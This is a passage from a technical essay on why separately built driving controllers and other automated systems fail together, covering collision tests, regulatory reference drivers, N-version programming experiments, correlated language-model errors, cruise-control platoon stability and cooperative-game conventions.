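| Collisions, all trials | 84% | 88% | 2% |

The CR-V and the CX-5 did not slow down at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see. This may be because both makers developed their systems with the standard dummy and never tried reflective clothing. That explanation is an inference, since Kidd and Spivey did not examine how the makers developed their systems. They suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the software too brittle.

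The results only partly fit the inference. In the dark with low beams, the CR-V didn't slow for plain black clothing either, even though that is fairly close to what the standard dummy wears. With road lighting, it slowed somewhat for white clothing, which is very different from the standard outfit. Glare from the strips might also confuse similar cameras, regardless of which dummy the engineers had used.

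The Forester is the best evidence that a shared test doesn't always lead to a shared failure. Subaru sells it in the same market, where it presumably faces the same standard dummy, yet it stopped in every trial but one. It is safer to conclude that buyers can't learn from a test with one outfit that the Forester stops for reflective strips and the other two cars don't.

### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

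Carmakers can choose their own simulators, but they must still pass the tests that governments require. In Europe, cars with automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a highway, need approval under UN Regulation 157. The regulation requires these systems to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, and it includes two mathematical models of such a driver.

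Makers and authorities can use the models as guidance on which crashes a human could have prevented. The models cover situations in which another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers in cut-ins.

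The competent and careful driver model (CCDM) detects a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. It waits 1.15 seconds to represent the time needed to perceive the risk and move to the brake. It then brakes hard, at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if it would otherwise reach the other car within 2 seconds.

None of these settings depends on how fast the other car moves sideways. If its sideways speed is $u$, it has moved at least this far by the time the model brakes:

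$$d = 0.375 + 1.15\,u$$

That distance is just under 1 meter at 0.5 m/s and about 2.7 meters at 2 m/s. At the higher speed, the other car may already be well inside the lane.

The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent.

Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers as they drove. In each case they removed the driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until one of the models braked. The other car followed its recorded path. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

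The CCDM braked in 34 cases and was later than the human in 27 of them (79%). Its median delay was half a second, and it crashed three times, always when the other car moved sideways quickly. The FSM never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, by more than 2 seconds in five, and once reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM does not behave like the competent driver it is supposed to represent and that the FSM is overly careful.

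The sample is small, and the drivers were probably not exceptional. Two-thirds were under 35, and the selection left out many cases where a careful driver had slowed down early. This makes the CCDM look worse in the comparison, because a model of a careful driver should have reacted before these drivers did.

An error in a reference driver works much like NAVSIM's forgiveness rule. If the reference driver crashes, the crash counts as one that a human could not have prevented, so an authority that relied on the CCDM could excuse an automated car for the same crash. Every maker would get the same leniency for fast cut-ins. An authority that relied on the FSM could make the opposite error and fail a car for a crash that no human would have avoided.

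A weak reference driver is less harmful than a bad neighbor model used in training, because it only sets a minimum. Makers can still build systems that brake earlier than the CCDM does. But if several makers tune their systems just to pass, those systems could all end up behaving alike, close to that minimum.

The regulation also sets some conditions directly. In the 2021 text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the specific requirement for cut-ins applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For conditions it doesn't specify, the text uses the general comparison with a competent driver.

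An examiner could create some unseen tests within the three situations by choosing speeds and gaps that the maker has not tried. There is less room for unseen tests outside those situations, because neither model describes what a competent driver does when someone speeds up to close a gap. Both models also represent only braking, so they can't be used to judge when a driver should steer around a hazard.

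### Newer UN rules and China's mandatory standard

A UN forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026. It keeps the human benchmark. A system must match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

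A parallel UN rule, known as a global technical regulation, puts more of the burden of proof on the maker. According to *ADS* (2026), a summary by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, makers must manage safety throughout the system's life, test it in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring it after sale. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

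If makers build their own safety cases, their tests can differ more than under a fixed list, but two makers could still base their evidence on the same simulator. A June proposal, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would require each maker to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools it uses. An authority that compared these documents might notice that several makers depend on the same simulator, although that doesn't appear to be the proposal's purpose.

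China has gone further toward common tests. Its standard GB 44721-2026, published on July 30, 2026, becomes mandatory on July 1, 2027. It applies to cars and goods vehicles with Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no person within their operating conditions. The standard excludes automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

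This standard, too, requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes requirements for specific scenarios and tests adapted to Chinese traffic. Approval involves a review of the company, an audit of its safety documents and tests by a third party. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, lists separate national standards for the third party's track, road and simulation tests.

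*Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 2022 track standard sets out the procedure, the test methods and the conditions for passing. Every maker can read these and practice for them. Another common test may follow, since China published a draft mandatory standard in September for testing whether automated cars obey traffic rules, and a draft law would make such a test a condition of producing or importing them.

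The road tests are the least predictable, because no one scripts the traffic on a public road. But a short drive is unlikely to include rare behavior, such as a driver who refuses to brake for a merging car. SESEC doesn't mention any scenarios that testers keep secret from makers, though such scenarios would be a stronger safeguard against practicing for the test.

In an interview in Xiao (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, says that engineers have no coverage criterion for automated vehicles. This means they cannot show that their tests include every dangerous situation. Such criteria exist for conventional software. Without one, a manufacturer can pass every test on an official list and still not know which dangerous situations the list leaves out.

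Sifakis nevertheless prefers China's rules and compliance tests to the American practice of letting carmakers publish their own mileage figures. He advises a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run robotaxis, so he has a stake in how regulators treat them. He counts about 15 kinds of maneuver that a car performs. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen maneuvers make 105 pairs, not counting variations in weather or other drivers' behavior.

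## How to measure whether separately built controllers fail together

To measure whether two controllers fail together, a tester has to run both in the same scenarios, record every outcome and count the scenarios in which both fail. Average scores don't show this overlap. The tester also needs an expected count for comparison. The count that independent failures would produce is too low for this purpose, because separately built controllers tend to exceed it even if their developers share nothing.

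### Why separate teams' failures overlap

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted several teams to write separate versions of the same flight-control or reactor software so that one team's mistake would not disable the whole system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculated how often such programs should be expected to fail together. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied similar reasoning to hardware whose chance of failure depends on its environment, and this reasoning applies equally well to controllers.

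Imagine every controller that developers might build for a certain job, and let $q(x)$ be the fraction of them that fail in situation $x$. Pick two at random, each without regard to the other. In situation $x$ both fail with probability $q(x)^2$, so within any one situation their failures are independent. But situations arise at random, and some are harder than others. Averaging over all of them gives:

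$$P(\text{one fails}) = \mathbb{E}[q], \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[q^2] = (\mathbb{E}[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

If two controllers failed independently, they would fail together with a probability equal to the square of the average failure probability. On average, the actual probability is that square plus the variance in failure probability across situations, so it can't be lower. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two are equal only if every situation is equally hard. Otherwise, one controller's failure is a sign that the situation is hard, which makes the other's failure more likely.

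Suppose a simulator mismodels 1% of situations. Half of the controllers trained in it fail in any one of those, and 0.1% fail in any other situation. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00599$$

$$\mathbb{E}[q^2] = 0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.0025$$

Each controller fails in about 0.6% of situations. If failures were independent, two controllers would fail together in about one situation in 28,000. They actually fail together in one situation in 400, 70 times as often. In a test of 1,000 situations, each would fail about six times, including two or three times when the other also failed.

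These are averages over randomly chosen controllers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a particular pair can be much better or worse than the average, and that in practice nobody knows $q(x)$. The formula shows why a tester should not assume independence, but finding out how often two actual products fail together requires testing them.

### Controllers from different simulators

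Littlewood and Miller generalized the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let teams use different methods, such as different programming languages, so that each method has its own hard situations. A simulator is a method in this sense, because it influences which controllers developers end up with. If $q_A(x)$ is the fraction of controllers from simulator A that fail in situation $x$, and $q_B(x)$ the fraction from simulator B, then one of each fail together with probability:

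$$\mathbb{E}[q_A q_B] = \mathbb{E}[q_A]\,\mathbb{E}[q_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if situations that are hard for A's controllers tend to be hard for B's too. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the controllers fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If both simulators mismodel 1% of situations and the failure rates are the same as before, joint failures depend on how much the two sets of mismodeled situations overlap.

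| Share of A's mismodeled situations that B also mismodels | Both controllers fail in | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 situation in 400 | 70 times as often |
| One in ten | 1 in 3,800 | 7 times as often |
| One in a hundred, the overlap expected by chance | 1 in 28,000 | equally often |
| None | 1 in 91,000 | 0.3 times as often |

Using different simulators can make joint failures much rarer, even if the simulators share some errors. If they share one error in ten, joint failures are about 90% rarer than with a single simulator. But two simulators that both contain IDM would presumably mismodel many of the same merges.

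Negative covariance is probably rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from one programming experiment and a negative one in another. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

### Two experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different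 set for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all the versions on the same million test cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

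About half of the faults involved more than one version, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all appeared in versions from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others.

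Advocates of multi-version software disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test.

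Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million cases. Two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115.36 expected under independence. Most of the failing programs contained the same mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages often didn't help. In 81 of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed in exactly the same cases.

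Neither experiment involved a simulator. Teams that share only a problem, or agents that share a problem and probably much of their training data, can fail together several times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A similarly high rate of joint failure between two planners would therefore not be enough to show that their simulator caused it.

### Why voting does not protect a fleet

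The usual reason to write several versions is to let them vote. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

That average makes voting look more effective against shared faults than it was. A single bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs can outvote it. The worst group still failed 419 times. If 18 of the 48 programs failed in the same 419 cases and voting corrected every other failure, the average for a group would be 130.96, almost exactly the published figure, which suggests that voting removed the separate mistakes but not the shared one.

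Eckhardt and Lee's model gives the same result. In a situation where each controller fails with probability $q$, a majority of three fails with probability:

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

This is far below $q$ when $q$ is small, equal to $q$ when $q$ is one half, and above $q$ when $q$ is between one half and one. In the example with one shared simulator, voting would reduce failures from 0.6% of situations to 0.5%, compared with about 0.01% if failures were independent.

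Voting also requires that the programs in a group receive the same input at the same moment and that another program compare their answers before anything happens. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. Cars from different makers have no such arrangement. When a car merges from a ramp, only its own planner controls the merge, and a better planner in another maker's car can't overrule it.

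When a fleet's controllers don't vote, correlation concentrates their failures in fewer situations. If ten makers each train one planner in the simulator from the example, at least three of the ten planners fail in about one situation in 106. With the same individual failure rates and no correlation, that would happen in one situation in 40,000.

### The effective number of independent systems

Researchers sometimes summarize correlation as an effective number of independent systems. If $N$ systems each have errors of the same size, and the errors of every pair have correlation $r$, then:

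$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

The formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of systems, comes from averaging estimates. Averaging $N$ estimates with independent errors divides the error variance of a single estimate by $N$, but if the errors are correlated, it is divided only by $N_{\text{eff}}$. This number falls from $N$ when $r = 0$ to 1 when $r = 1$. As $N$ grows, it approaches $1/r$, so adding systems of the same kind soon stops helping.

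Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how correlated language models' errors are. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. That count stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 for groups of 5 to 40 copies. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them would count as 2.2 independent forecasters.

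In the simulator example, the correlation between two controllers' failures is 0.41. Ten controllers are therefore equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that figure above about 2.4.

When failures are rare, the correlation can be low even if one program fails every time another does. Knight and Leveson found a fault that made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. If these had been the only failures, the correlation would have been just 0.40, because the two failure rates were so different. The effective number describes how well systems do when someone combines their answers. Cars on a road act separately, so the joint failure rate is more useful for their controllers.

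### The choice of baseline

Whether controllers fail together "too often" depends on the baseline rate chosen for comparison. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed how much the answer can change with that choice. They reanalyzed two large sets of multiple-choice results, from 72 and 451 language models, in which earlier research had found excess agreement.

The earlier baselines accounted for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues added difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, and assumes that, given both, the test-takers' answers are independent. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

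The difficulty estimates came from the models being compared, so a question that they all got wrong for a shared reason would look hard. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models were largely independent. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, because some of these could answer questions that OpenAI's models could not. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when almost every system in the comparison shares them. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

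The same thing can happen with simulators. In the 1% of situations that the example's simulator mismodels, half of the controllers fail, so two fail together a quarter of the time. This is the rate expected if controllers fail independently in situations this difficult. A tester who estimated difficulty from these controllers alone would find no excess, even though the simulator had caused nearly all of the joint failures.

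The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. A regulator who needs to know how many cars could fail at once should count all joint failures, whatever caused them. Knight and Leveson made this point about their programs, and it is a good reason not to adjust a risk estimate for difficulty. A researcher who wants to know whether the simulator caused the joint failures must adjust for difficulty, and should estimate it from controllers trained in other simulators, or perhaps from human drivers. Jo and colleagues recommend that testers state why they chose their baselines, include varied systems, and check whether the conclusion holds under more than one baseline.

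### Other causes of joint failures

Similar sensors, as well as hard situations, can make controllers fail in the same places. For example, glare may be why two of the cars in the track tests didn't slow for reflective strips.

Shared data is harder to separate from a shared simulator, because developers often build simulators from recordings. Singh's experiments with the walking robot show that simulators built from the same recording can behave differently. Some almost never predicted a fall, while a version with five output branches predicted one in every run by about step 17. Policies trained in these two kinds of simulator would learn from opposite errors.

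When separately built systems fail together, it can be hard to tell the causes apart afterwards. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar architecture as possible reasons, but could not separate their effects.

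*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to find out why they make the same errors. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that holds for planners, those built by separate, careful developers could fail in increasingly similar ways as they improve.

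Kim and colleagues also found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. They knew of no public connection between the models. An undisclosed shared component would explain this agreement, and a researcher who compares commercial planners could also be unaware of a component they share.

Training methods alone can make models' errors more correlated. Begin and colleagues compared a model before and after preference optimization, a training step that makes its answers more like those evaluators preferred. The correlation between the errors of separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between companies, because the experiment isolated one training step.

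The board game Go is a useful case because a computer can simulate its rules exactly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

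The same opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low rates understate how widespread the weakness was, because the opponent had trained only against KataGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the opponent's games and beat Leela Zero with it. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

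A shared training method is the likelier cause of this weakness, since an error in the simulated rules can't explain it. KataGo learned by self-play, as programs of this type generally do, and the copies it played against evidently didn't use the ring trick often enough for it to learn a defense. Each developer's program trained against different simulated opponents, but producing them the same way seems to have left a similar gap. Planners trained by self-play at separate companies might have the same blind spots for this reason, even if the companies shared no code.

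### An experiment that would isolate the simulator

To find out how much a shared simulator contributes, researchers would have to vary the simulator and the training algorithm separately. They could run one driving simulator with four different neighbor models, for example log replay, IDM, SMART and a diffusion model. With each neighbor model, they would train planners using four algorithms, three times each with different random seeds, for a total of 48 planners. They would keep the recordings, sensor inputs, scoring rule and amount of training the same.

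All 48 would then drive the same scenarios in a test environment that none of them had trained in. For every planner and every scenario, the researchers would record whether it failed. The planners form 1,128 pairs:

| Training neighbor model | Algorithm | Pairs | What could make the two fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 48 | all the causes below |
| Same | Different | 216 | neighbor model, plus the causes in the last row |
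| Different | Same | 216 | algorithm, plus the causes in the last row |
| Different | Different | 648 | hard situations, common data, common sensors |

The important comparison is between pairs that share only the neighbor model and pairs that share neither the neighbor model nor the algorithm. Let $q_{A1}(x)$ be the chance that a planner trained with neighbor model A and algorithm 1 fails in situation $x$, and define $q_{A2}$, $q_{B1}$ and $q_{B2}$ in the same way. The difference in joint failure rates is:

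$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[q_{A1}q_{A2} + q_{B1}q_{B2}] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[q_{A1}q_{B2} + q_{B1}q_{A2}] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q_{A1}-q_{B1})(q_{A2}-q_{B2})\big]$$

Each bracket on the right is the change in one algorithm's failure rate when A replaces B, so difficulty unrelated to the neighbor model cancels out. The result is positive if the replacement tends to make the same situations harder, or the same ones easier, for both algorithms. It is zero if the neighbor model makes no difference.

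The result is also positive if A produces planners that are worse in every situation. The researchers can remove this effect by subtracting the rate expected if failures were independent from each joint failure rate, which leaves half the covariance of the two changes.

Each planner belongs to many of the 216 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. To judge whether a difference is due to chance, the researchers could shuffle the neighbor-model labels among planners trained with the same algorithm, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. If shuffled labels rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

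The test would also need many scenarios. In the example with 1% of situations mismodeled, a test set the size of nuPlan's standard one, about 1,100 scenarios, would contain only about 11 of those situations. Showing that joint failures are rare takes even more. By a calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give for single systems, a tester needs about 4,600 scenarios without a failure to be 99% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, and 4.6 million for one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

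Even a large experiment would miss some errors. If none of the four neighbor models included drivers who speed up to close a gap, all 48 planners would be unprepared for them. Their joint failures would then look like the result of a hard situation and cancel out of the comparison. The experiment measures only the effect of errors on which the neighbor models differ, so it gives a lower bound on the simulators' combined harm. The test environment must also include drivers who close gaps this way, or the failures won't appear.

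No study appears to have done all of this, but several have done part of it. *PolySim* (2025) describes humanoid robot controllers trained separately in three simulators (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis) and then tested in simulators they had not trained in. That is close to the right design, but the results are average success rates and tracking errors, which can't show whether two controllers failed at the same movements.

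*UniLab* (2026) reports a smaller test with two simulators. Its developers trained one policy in each and ran each policy in both simulators. In three tasks where a robot copies a recorded movement, the average position error changed by less than 2 centimeters when a policy switched simulators. The training rewards also differed between the simulators, so any difference between the policies might not be due to the simulators' physics.

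*SO-101 Bench* (2026) comes closer to comparing the failures themselves. It sorts a robot arm's mistakes by type under two policies, one trained and tested in the real world and the other trained in simulation and tested in a simulated copy of the same setup. With familiar objects, imprecise placement caused 69% of the real failures and 62% of the simulated ones. But the two policies had different training data, and the paper says this comparison can't show that the simulator caused the difference in their success rates.

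An easier first step would be to publish the outcome of every scenario instead of only the averages. With those from the SMART study, for example, anyone could count how often each pair of planners failed together under IDM and under SMART. These counts would not isolate the cause of the joint failures, because the planners differ in many ways.

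## What happens when controllers trained on the same neighbor model meet

Most of the tests described so far put only one trained controller in each scene. They can't show the second form of harm, in which trained controllers meet and each behaves differently from the neighbor model the other trained with.

### Three air conditioners in one room

Suppose a room is 1 degree too cold. Every minute, an air conditioner that can both heat and cool measures how far the temperature is from the target and removes a fraction $k$ of the difference, called its gain. The developer tested the unit in a simulator where any other devices in the room do nothing, and chose a gain of 0.9. In that simulator, the room is a tenth of a degree too cold after one minute and a hundredth after two.

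Now put several such units in the room, each from a different developer, and let them all measure at the same moment. Each one responds to the whole deviation, so their corrections add up:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - k_1 - k_2 - \dots - k_n)\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation after $t$ minutes. It shrinks to zero only if the factor in parentheses is between −1 and 1, so the gains must add up to less than 2.

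| Gains | Factor | Deviation after 1, 2 and 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −1.7 | −1.7, 2.89, −4.91 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.13 |

With two units, the room is 0.8 degrees too warm after one minute and 0.64 degrees too cold after two, and the swing slowly fades. With three units, the swing grows, even though each unit works as its developer designed it to. Even a test with two units would not have revealed this problem.

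In the last row, two developers expected three units to share the work, so they divided the gain of 0.9 by three. The room settles even though the other developer assumed passive neighbors. This is because the gains add up to less, not because they differ. The swing still grows with gains of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while three gains of 0.3 work as well as a single unit with 0.9. Choosing gains independently can also fail. If each developer tossed a coin between 0.9 and 0.3, at least two of them would get 0.9 half the time, and the swing would grow. A single toss for all three would make growth equally likely, but usually faster.

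Real systems also have delays, limits and sometimes the ability to adapt. If the units respond to measurements that are a minute old, their gains must add up to less than 1 for the temperature to settle. A single unit with a gain of 0.9 then barely settles, and the mixture in the last row no longer settles. Limited heating and cooling power would eventually stop the swings from growing, but would not end them. A unit that adapts could detect that the room responds more strongly than expected and lower its gain.

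The example also assumes that all the units act at once. If they took turns, the second would have only 0.1 degrees left to correct and the third only 0.01, so the same three units would work well together.

Internet software commonly uses random delays to keep clients from acting at the same time. *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You*, a blog post from Educated Guesswork, explains that when a busy server restarts, the load can bring it down again if every client reconnects immediately. Each client therefore waits for a random time and doubles its wait after a failed attempt. The random waits spread out the reconnections even if all the clients run identical software. Data centers pose a similar problem when they disconnect from a power grid at the same time.

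The post also recounts how dozens of Waymo cars kept turning around in one San Francisco driveway for weeks, sometimes lining up. A single car turning there would have bothered nobody. The case shows how identical controllers can cause problems together, but because all the cars belonged to one company, it doesn't show the effects of a simulator shared between companies.

### Platoons of production cars

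Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap to the car ahead. It provides some of the best field evidence on what happens when automated controllers meet, because many makers sell it and researchers can rent the cars. Researchers drive several of these cars in a line, called a platoon, and have the lead car brake briefly. The platoon is string stable if the disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. If the disturbance grows, light braking at the front can force a car farther back to brake hard.

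Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two makers. They fitted a mathematical model to each car and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. To check this, they had seven identical cars follow a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. The last car dropped below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The slowdown had grown from 6 to 25 mph, or about 23% per car on average. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph.

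Platoons of mixed makes have also amplified braking. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of ten cars of seven brands, driven in several orders. On a nearly flat track, the disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last when all the cars used their shortest gap. With the longest gap, it shrank to about half. On a track with hills and curves, disturbances typically grew at every setting. The paper also describes a 2019 test in which Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars from four makers almost 500 kilometers on public roads. That platoon became unstable when all the cars used adaptive cruise control, with a risk of rear-end collisions.

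The cause is different from that in the air conditioner example. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. For the kind of controller that Gunter and colleagues fitted, and without any delay, it becomes:

$$k_1T^2 + 2k_2T \ge 2$$

Here $T$ is the car's target time gap, $k_1$ is how strongly it responds to an error in the gap, and $k_2$ is how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. For the seven cars at two settings each, the left side is between 0.30 and 0.89, so these cars would amplify braking even if their sensors had no delay. Unlike the air conditioners, which overreact, the cars react too weakly for the gap they keep.

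Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow response to makers prioritizing a smooth, comfortable ride. Ciuffo and colleagues note that the law treats the system as a comfort feature and sets no requirements for its effect on traffic. They regard the instability as a general property of the control logic on the market, because it did not depend on the order of the brands in the line. The common cause therefore seems to be that makers share the goal of designing for the people in the car but not for the traffic behind it. These tests don't show which simulators or neighbor models the makers used, so they are not evidence that a shared simulator makes platoons unstable.

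Human drivers amplify braking too. In a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues review, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues caution that cruise control may still do better than people.

However, a common model may have made researchers too optimistic. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, two early simulation studies used IDM to represent cars with adaptive cruise control and predicted that jams would largely disappear if a fifth of cars had it. IDM can be string stable with suitable settings, so the studies may have been right about the cars they simulated, but the cars that manufacturers sold behaved differently.

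Adding a different controller helps if it dampens disturbances. A car that halved disturbances would cancel the growth from about three of the cars in Gunter and colleagues' platoon. When Ciuffo and colleagues set one or two cars in the middle of the line to the longest gap and the rest to the shortest, stability improved slightly, mainly for the cars nearby. In their tests, a Toyota RAV4 seemed to dampen disturbances at every setting, but they warn that its position in the line may explain this.

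Better information about the traffic ahead can help more. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2014 test in which four cars amplified disturbances with ordinary adaptive cruise control but not with a version that exchanged data by radio. Donà, Mattas and colleagues argue in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (2022) that cars could achieve string stability without radio by watching several vehicles ahead. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024) reports that one production car already reacts to the vehicle in front of its leader. This improved its string stability by only about 10%, but doubled the shortest time to collision.

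### Conventions in cooperative games

Cars can exchange data by radio only if they use the same message format, which is a convention. Agents that train together can develop their own conventions and come to work better with one another than with agents they haven't trained with. Researchers measure this with cross-play, in which they train several agents separately and then pair them.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents to play the game by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner interpreted the hint as "play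 your second card".

All 12 agents had trained with the same rules, simulator and basic algorithm, so a shared simulator does not by itself produce shared conventions. Hu and colleagues then shuffled the colors separately for each player during training, so that no convention could depend on a particular color. Together with an extra training task, this raised the cross-play score to 22.07 without lowering the self-play score. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with shuffled colors lost even more in cross-play when three different agents played together.

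In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Hanabi, with or without a description of conventions that Hanabi players have written down. They also included an outside partner, a bot that follows those conventions.

| How the agent was made | Score with itself | With a separate run of the same method | With the convention bot |
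|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| The same, steered toward a program based on the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions not given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |

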